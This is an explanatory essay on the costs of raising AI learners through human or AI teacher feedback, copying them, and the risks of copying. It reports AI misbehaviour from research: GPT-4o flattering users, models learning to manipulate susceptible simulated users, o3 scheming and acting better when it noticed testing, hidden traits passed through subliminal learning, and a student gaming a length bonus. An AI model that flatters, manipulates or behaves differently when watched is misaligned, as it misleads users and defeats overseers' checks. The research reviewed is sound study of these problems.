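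Developers already train models on users' reactions, and the results are not encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A parent who rewarded a child only for pleasing her might get a similar result, but most parents also care how the child will turn out.

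Averaging over many users doesn't necessarily help. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real people might react differently, but the reason for the result seems quite general, which is that a learner that can tell people apart can learn a different way of earning approval from each kind.

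Some users will also try to teach the learner bad behavior for fun. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

A developer could avoid much of this by choosing its users. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users volunteered for an hour a week, they would provide 70,000 hours each week, enough for the active care in four childhoods. The developer could screen the volunteers and assign the same dozen to one learner for years. This would be a much better upbringing than ordinary traffic provides, and the volunteers might do it well. But it would bring back the delay, because volunteers talk no faster than employees and are freer to leave.

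### A teacher model that corrects

A teacher model removes the delay and most of the cost. If the teacher reads 1,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 50 for each of 1.5 million turns, an 18-year upbringing would cost about $1,900, at round prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The same amount of talk from people paid $31 an hour came to $223,000. The developer could also keep the same teacher model, unchanged, throughout the upbringing.

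In 2025, BabyLM's organisers added an interaction track to test whether such a teacher helps a small learner. Entrants could let a student model learn from a larger one, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The student could receive at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and could produce at most 100 million of its own. The teacher could provide text or scores, but entrants could not show the student the teacher's parameters or the probabilities it assigned to words. This rule is sensible for comparing students with children, who have no direct access to their parents' thoughts.

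Charpentier and colleagues built a reference system that works like a parent finishing a child's sentence properly:

1. The student receives the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, more coherent and more relevant to what came before.
3. The student trains on the corrected passage by predicting each word from the ones before it, and goes through it seven times.
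4. In two more passes, the student compares the two continuations, and training makes the teacher's version more probable relative to its own.

The system repeats this with new passages for 20 rounds. The student averaged 54.1 on the language tasks. Four groups entered ten models, and the winner averaged 54.4. Both scores are below the 55.4 that the same type of network, GPT-2, achieved by reading the corpus with no teacher. The students with teachers scored higher on human-likeness, with 20.4 and 20.8 compared with 17.1. The organisers want to continue with the method but judged it less effective so far than plain pretraining on text.

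### A teacher model that gives marks

The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless concludes that one million words of interaction with a teacher were worth 410 million words of ordinary training. A student model continued the opening of a fairy tale, and the teacher scored the story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity but did not correct it. Reinforcement learning then trained the student to write stories that scored higher, with a bonus for length. After 331,200 stories, a student first trained on 90 million words scored higher than one trained on 500 million words without a teacher. The 410 million is the difference between those two amounts.

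This is less impressive than it sounds. The students read the same 90 million words of training text repeatedly, so the comparison is between a million words of feedback and 410 million words of rereading, or about four and a half more passes through the text. A million words over 331,200 stories is about three words per story, which suggests that the count covers little besides the three marks. To get this feedback, the student also had to write about 20 million words of its own.

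The same teacher gave the marks and judged the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the student learning what this teacher marks highly. Most scores on the standard tests barely changed. The largest change was in keeping track of what happens to people and objects, where the score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Practising stories could plausibly have produced this small gain.

Mayer Martins and colleagues also found that marks help only if the student already knows some language. A student that had read 20 million words learned to earn the bonus by writing longer stories, but the stories remained bad. Marks began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 million words. This fits Turing's worry about reward and punishment, since a student that always gets zero learns almost nothing from its marks.

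Still, the experiment shows why developers find AI teachers attractive. A person who took half a minute to read and mark each story would need 2,760 hours to mark them all, at a cost of about $128,000 with overheads. The interaction stage took 20 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $100 to rent for that time.

### Conversation without much understanding

Stories leave out the back-and-forth of conversation, which two other groups tried to teach directly. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) first tried talking to existing small models. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one repeated the question and added that winter was about to begin. They then had a model trained on 100 million words continue excerpts from telephone conversations. A teacher rewrote each reply, and over five rounds the model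 learned to prefer the rewritten versions.

The best students' replies became more grammatical and better connected on the surface. The researchers then judged eight-turn conversations between student and teacher. Even the best student passed only on grammar and cohesion, and failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. The teacher's side of the conversations failed on the same four, which suggests that even a competent speaker converses poorly with an incoherent partner.

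Parents adjust their speech to what a child can follow, so Salhan and colleagues also tried a teacher whose language became harder in steps. This added little, and the student did about as well when the steps ran from hard to easy. The researchers suggest that examples of good speech aren't enough without feedback on the learner's own attempts. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different teachers, so comparing them can't show whether feedback made the difference.

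Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on 10 million words of real conversation between children and caregivers. It did poorly on grammar, scoring 56% on BLiMP compared with 72% for a model trained on the mixed corpus, but it was better at recognising a sensible reply. Given a caregiver's words, it preferred the child's real answer to a random one of the same length 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the other model.

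They then tried to improve the model in two ways. Showing it pairs of good and bad replies raised the score to 68.4% when the good replies came from real children, but only to 64.9% when Llama wrote them. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for its own answers. They tested four kinds of reward, such as similarity to Llama's answer or a mark from another language model, and all four lowered the score, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. None of the methods improved performance on the formal grammar tests.

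Padovani and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lennart Stöpler and colleagues, in which a "child" model summarised a passage and a "caregiver" model answered a question using only the summary. The child model was rewarded when the caregiver model answered correctly. The training changed how the child model wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests.

These results don't rule out AI caregivers. The student models were tiny, the teachers were small by current standards, and most of the tests measured grammar, which the students had already largely learned from text. A stronger learner might gain much more from the same teaching. But developers can't yet cite an experiment in which an AI caregiver's replies helped a beginning learner the way a parent's replies help a child.

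### Raising a model on written principles

AI feedback works much better on models that have already been trained on trillions of words, and large developers routinely use it to shape their systems' behaviour. The best-known method comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and trained a model in two stages. In the first, the model answered a provocative question, criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produced two answers, another model chose the one that fitted a principle better, and many thousands of these choices became the reward for reinforcement learning. AI replaced people in judging harmlessness, but not in judging helpfulness.

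The human contribution has since grown but is still small compared with the caregiver interaction in a childhood. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, with more than 20,000 words on how Claude should behave and why. Reading it aloud would take about two and a half hours, roughly as long as people spend speaking to a typical small child over three or four days. Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. So a few people write the principles, and the model produces as many examples from them as the developer wants.

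Some evidence suggests that this can produce a stable character. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues gave small open models a variety of personalities. A teacher model answered questions while following a written description of the character, and each small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote about itself and talked to itself in character, and was trained on the results. These personalities held up better under attempts to break them than personalities set by an instruction at the start of a conversation, and the models' general abilities barely declined. One of the personalities was malevolent, so the method can instill bad characters as well as good ones.

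Principles can also reduce particular kinds of misconduct. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a short set of rules against secretly working around its instructions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reported that covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. However, the trained model was also more likely to notice that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. Parents face the same problem with children who behave well only when someone is watching, but they can at least see the child in thousands of unplanned situations over many years.

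Such training is a kind of upbringing, probably the closest that developers now provide. It gives the learner prompt feedback on its own actions, in practically unlimited amounts. But it usually consists of separate exercises in which the model answers, receives a judgement and moves on to an unrelated question, so nobody remembers a promise it broke in an earlier exercise. Developers could build longer simulated relationships with a teacher that remembers earlier episodes, which would be much cheaper than employing people. It is not known whether a learner would carry anything from a simulated friendship into its dealings with real people.

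### Where the teacher's values come from

Llama-3.1-8B, which taught most of the BabyLM students, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text before Meta adjusted it with human ratings and AI-written examples. Its standards for judging whether one fairy tale was more creative than another came from all of that training, which the student's limit of 100 million words doesn't count. A child's word count doesn't include her mother's schooling either, but her mother learned to judge stories from far fewer words than the model, whose training text amounts to roughly 100,000 childhoods of words.

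The written principles narrow the teacher's judgements without determining them. A rule such as "be kind" doesn't settle whether to tell a proud beginner that his novel is bad. The teacher has to interpret the rule using habits from its training text and from the contractors who rated its answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Cameron Tice and colleagues, 2026) showed that models behaved worse when trained on more stories and articles about badly behaved AI, and better when trained on more about well-behaved AI. A teacher may therefore get some of its values from the science fiction in its training text.

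A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data it produces. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model only on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations. The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same or very similar models, so a developer could reduce the risk by choosing an unrelated teacher. Many developers instead use a model to judge others from the same family because it is convenient.

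Human parents also pass on faults they don't know about, but those faults differ across a society's millions of parents, and children learn from neighbours, teachers and friends too. If most developers relied on the same few teacher models, the same mistake could turn up in nearly every learner. Using several unrelated teacher models would help, but only to the extent that they hadn't all been trained on the same internet data.

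If a learner with innate social drives spent its whole childhood with AI systems, it might come to care about AI systems and regard people as outsiders. Goslings that hatch in front of a person will follow that person instead of a goose, because their instinct only loosely specifies what a parent looks like. The goslings are only an analogy, but they are a reason to give the learner some human company even if a teacher model could supply everything else.

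A developer might instead have people raise one learner over 208 days, test it thoroughly, and then use it as the teacher to raise later learners at full speed. The values would come from caregivers the developer had chosen, and the developer would pay for their time only once. But somebody would first have to show that the human upbringing had worked. Any fault the tests missed would be passed on to every later learner, and each new generation of teachers could add faults of its own.

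## Supplying an upbringing to many copies

A developer that raises one learner and then copies it pays the caregivers once, however many copies it makes. If it makes the copies first and raises each one separately, the cost grows with the number of copies and soon exceeds what any company could pay. The total therefore depends far more on when the developer makes the copies than on the caregivers' wages.

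One formula covers both cases and everything in between. Suppose an upbringing costs C, the developer makes N copies, and a fraction f of the upbringing happens before the copying. The shared part costs fC once, and each copy then needs another (1 − f)C of its own. The cost per copy is:

C × (f/N + 1 − f)

Having an adult present for all 92,000 waking hours would cost about $2.8 million in wages at $30 an hour, with overheads adding perhaps half as much again. For a million copies, the wages per copy are:

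| Share of the upbringing done before copying | Wages per copy |
|---|---|
| All of it | $2.80 |
| 99% | $28,000 |
| 90% | $280,000 |
| None | $2.8 million |

Leaving the last 1% of the upbringing until after copying makes each copy about 10,000 times more expensive. That 1% is 920 hours, or a little over two months of a child's waking life.

### Copying a finished learner

In an interview with Boing Boing (2010), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang objected to stories in which an AI is a loyal butler from the moment someone switches it on. It takes years to turn a person into a useful employee, and he expected an AI to need something similar. He thought a developer might be able to copy the AI once it was trained, but somebody would still have to do the slow work of raising the first one.

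But the developer can copy the learner only into networks of the same design, because parameters trained in one design are generally useless in another. A new design may therefore need a new upbringing. The developer could train the new network on recordings of the old upbringing, but the caregivers in those recordings are responding to the old learner's mistakes.

New designs appear often. Chiang told James Yeh, in *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, that Apple had released ten versions of the iPhone during his cat's lifetime. An 18-year upbringing would take far too long at that pace. If the developer brought out a new design every year, even 5,000 hours of live contact, running around the clock, would take 208 days, or 57% of the year. The delay would matter much more than the wages for those hours, which would be only $150,000.

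### Paying for failed attempts

Failed attempts add little to the cost per copy. Ten full upbringings would cost $28 million, or $28 for each of a million copies. But ten attempts in a row would take 5.7 years at 208 days each, or 180 years at the speed of a human childhood.

The developer could run all ten attempts at once and finish in 208 days, but then it couldn't improve the design between attempts, which Turing planned to do with his child machines. Two rounds of five would take 416 days and let it improve the design once.

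The number of attempts needed depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost $80 million. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a design that lacked the necessary drives would fail every time.

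Saving the learner's parameters every night would make some failures cheaper, since the caregivers could return to the last good version. Going back three days loses 42 waking hours, or about $1,300 in wages. If the learner develops a habit of lying at four and the caregivers don't discover it until the learner is 16, they have to work out when the habit began and then repeat two thirds of the upbringing, at a cost of $1.8 million.

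A developer that needs many attempts is also more likely to mistake a failure for a success. Suppose 10 of every 100 upbringings work, and the final test passes all 10 of those but also 10% of the 90 failures. Then 9 of the 19 learners that pass are failures, so a developer that copied the first learner to pass would have a 47% chance of copying a failure. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would need a test that passed no more than about one failure in 170. This would be hard to achieve if learners behaved better when they noticed they were being tested, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to do.

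### The same fault in a million copies

Each copy inherits whatever faults the tests missed. Suppose 1% of the learners that pass would still betray their users in some rare situation. If the developer raised a million learners separately, about 10,000 would have this fault, and the other 990,000 could notice and oppose them. If it raised one learner and copied it, there would be a 99% chance that no copy had the fault and a 1% chance that they all did.

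The expected number of bad learners is 10,000 in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous. A society can usually cope if one person in a hundred is dishonest, but it might not cope with a million AIs that all turned dishonest in the same situation. Nobody could rely on the copies to catch one another.

Raising ten learners and making 100,000 copies of each would reduce this risk for only $28 million. The chance that at least one of the ten had the fault would be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), but all ten would be very unlikely to have it. This again assumes that their faults are independent, and ten learners with the same design and similar caregivers could easily share one.

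An advantage of identical copies is that a test or repair of one applies to all of them. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update for everyone within days, but nobody can undo a bad upbringing across a whole generation of people that way. Still, withdrawing a system helps only if someone notices the fault before the copies do something irreversible.

### Partly raised, then sold

Chiang explores several kinds of copying in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a science-fiction novella about "digients", software creatures that live in virtual worlds and learn from experience. The story is useful for seeing what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how real systems would behave.

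In the story, Bryce Talbot trains a digient named Andro as his personal assistant and tries to sell it to a software company. The executives try out copies, but every copy wants to work only for Talbot. A filter that makes the new owner look and sound like him fools the copies for a couple of hours at most. The company hires Talbot to retrain Andro from earlier saved versions. Producing one that will work for anyone takes several years, and the company then sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Talbot couldn't have found the problem while he was the only person giving Andro orders, so a real developer would want to test a learner with strangers before copying it.

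Another company in the novella, Blue Gamma, copies its digients much earlier. It runs newborn digients through their first few months of experience in about a week. Once they are ready to learn language and social behaviour, it slows them to real time, and trainers in America, Australia and England take turns so that lessons can continue day and night. According to The Cultural Gutter (2010), the premise is that no algorithm can compress experience.

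Blue Gamma raises about a dozen mascots and sells digients to 100,000 customers in the first year. About half of these digients are copies of the mascots, and the company expects most people to want young ones that can't yet talk. The customers therefore do most of the raising, unpaid, and also pay the company for virtual food.

Digients that start out the same turn out very differently. Ana, a former zookeeper, raises a mascot called Jax for years, and he learns to read and builds a musical instrument that he plays by dancing. A man buys a copy of Jax and keeps it running for a year, but the copy never gets much beyond baby talk.

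The free labour doesn't last either. As the digients grow up, they need more attention than most customers want to give, so the customers suspend them, and Blue Gamma eventually closes. Volunteers open shelters for the unwanted digients. Some shelters restore each digient to an earlier saved state every few days so that it doesn't develop problems from feeling abandoned.

Researchers in the novella also try to do without people. They put copies of digients that can read on private islands with books and teaching software, and run them at high speed. The first populations all gradually lose their skills. One of Chiang's characters concludes that a mind needs other minds to develop. That may be true, but a fictional experiment isn't evidence for it.

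A real company that sold partly raised learners would face the same commercial problem. It could keep its costs low by leaving the rest of the upbringing to customers, but it couldn't make them continue once the learner became tiresome. If it guaranteed a full upbringing for every copy, it would have to hire people to take over whenever a customer gave up.

### A caregiver for every learner

If a developer raised a million learners separately, with one adult present for each learner's 92,000 waking hours, the work would take 92 billion hours. At 1,800 hours a year per caregiver, that would require about 2.8 million full-time caregivers for 18 years (92 billion ÷ 1,800 ÷ 18). At $30 an hour, their wages would total about $2.8 trillion, or $153 billion a year, which is around 15 times what The Verge's sources thought the AI industry spent on human data in 2025.

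The world has enough people to do this. The International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF, 2024) cites an International Labour Organization estimate of 381 million care workers in 2018, or 11.5% of global employment. The million learners would need about 0.7% of that number. But the estimate defines care work broadly, including schools, hospitals, social work and domestic service.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of childcare workers alone. Education International's *The ‘sum total’* explains that official data cover only a small part of the early-childhood workforce, since many young children are looked after informally or outside the education system. The United States has just under a million childcare jobs, and the developer would need nearly three times that many workers.

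Most childcare is unpaid. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 ILO Study Guide* (2025), women do an average of 4 hours and 25 minutes of unpaid care work a day. A million learners would need 14 million hours a day, which is the amount 3.2 million women provide at that rate. Unpaid care work also includes cooking, cleaning and looking after adults, so supplying those hours from childcare alone would take considerably more women.

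The developer couldn't simply recruit the women who now do this work unpaid. They are outside the labour force because other people already depend on them. UN DESA's *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating in the labour market* gives some idea of how many there are.

A million learners would be less than 1% of the roughly 130 million babies born each year, but human families raise those babies without charging for it. If the developer started a million new learners every year, it would eventually have 18 million in its care at once. It would then need 51 million caregivers, or 13% of the world's care workforce, and would pay $2.8 trillion a year.

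Developers would need far fewer caregivers if they supplied only active care. At 16,000 hours each, a million learners would need about 490,000 caregivers for 18 years, at a total cost of $480 billion. One adult could also look after several learners at once, as in a nursery. With four learners to an adult, covering all waking hours would take 710,000 caregivers instead of 2.8 million. The learners could still overhear a lot of speech, but each would get fewer replies.

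A faster upbringing would need more caregivers at once. Giving a million learners 5,000 hours of live contact each within 208 days would take about five million caregivers working in shifts. The wages would total only $150 billion, but the developer would have to find, train and supervise five million people for a job that lasted seven months.

### Ten conversations at once

Byrnes's suggestion that ten copies talk to ten people for an hour and then pool what they learned also uses copies, but only temporarily. The developer would have to choose how to merge them. Suppose the learner's parameters are θ before the conversations, and that the conversations change them by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on up to Δ₁₀. The developer could add all the changes to θ, or it could add their average:

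- adding: θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀)
- averaging: θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) ÷ 10

Averaging and adding can both distort what the learner is taught. If only one of ten people explains that it is rude to read other people's letters, averaging leaves that lesson at roughly a tenth of its strength, while adding keeps it at full strength. But if all ten teach the learner to say thank you, adding makes that lesson about ten times as strong, and the learner may end up thanking people far too often. Better methods of merging could reduce these problems, but they would have to distinguish a good lesson that only one person happened to teach from one person's bad advice.

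Copies can also be merged only if they haven't become too different. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, Brendan McMahan and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of small networks on different examples of handwritten digits and averaged each pair's parameters. The average worked better than either network if the two had started from the same parameters, but much worse if they had started from different ones. Copies that had talked to different people for an hour would probably still be similar enough to merge, but copies that had lived with different families for ten years might not be.

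Even perfect merging would replace one long relationship with many short ones. If 100 copies shared 5,000 hours of contact equally, and each talked only to its own caregiver, the merged learner would have spent 50 hours with each of 100 people. People speak to a small child for 44 minutes a day, so a child receives 50 hours of speech in about ten weeks. The learner might understand people in general better than a child does, because it had met so many. But a six-year-old trusts her father to come back partly because he has come back a couple of thousand times, and a hundred caregivers working at the same time couldn't give the learner that history.

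Any part of the upbringing that has to happen in order with the same person limits how much time the developer can save. If that part is a fifth of the 5,000 hours, and 100 copies can share the rest, the upbringing takes 1,040 hours (1,000 + 4,000 ÷ 100), or 43 days around the clock. More copies could never bring it below 1,000 hours. Nobody knows what the fraction would be for an artificial learner, but it is probably higher for trust and honesty than for table manners.

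### Copies that go on learning

A developer could avoid further caregiving by releasing copies whose parameters never change, as developers mostly do with chatbots now. But a learner that worked like a brain would keep learning after release. Byrnes points out that programmers can choose its childhood environment but not the world it enters afterwards. Each of a million copies would have different experiences and might need someone to correct it.

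The attention each copy would get depends on the number of copies. ChatGPT's users spent an estimated 21 million hours a day writing messages in July 2025. If each of the 700 million weekly users had a separate copy that learned from them, each copy would get 1.8 minutes a day on average, compared with the 44 minutes of speech a small child gets.

Far fewer copies could handle the same traffic. If a reply takes ten seconds to produce, about 300,000 replies are in progress at any moment (2.57 billion × 10 ÷ 86,400), so 300,000 copies working without a break would be enough. Each copy would get 71 hours of users' writing time a day, because on average three people would be writing to it at once. Each would also have more than 2,000 users a week, which would make it hard to form a relationship with any of them.

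Professional trainers could supply little of the interaction needed at the larger scale. The table assumes they work a total of 36,000 hours a day, which is the estimated total for everyone at Mercor.

| Copies that go on learning | Users' writing time per copy per day | Trainers' time per copy per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 71 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 million | 21 hours | 2 minutes |
| 700 million | 1.8 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

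Even if all 381 million care workers left their current jobs, they could give each of 700 million copies only about two and a half hours a day.

The developer could check a random sample of copies instead of looking after them all. If one copy in 1,000 had developed a particular fault, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such copy about 95% of the time. Checking 3,000 copies for half an hour each would cost $45,000 in wages. Sampling would be a good way to find common problems, provided the examiners recognised them. But if only one copy in a million had turned dangerous, a sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including one.

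Developers could also merge the copies every night, so that a correction to one could reach all the others. This would make much better use of people's time, but each copy would lose some of what it had learned about its own user, and bad lessons would spread too. If merging meant averaging across 700 million copies, each user's lesson would become 700 million times weaker, so a correction would have a noticeable effect only if a great many users made it.
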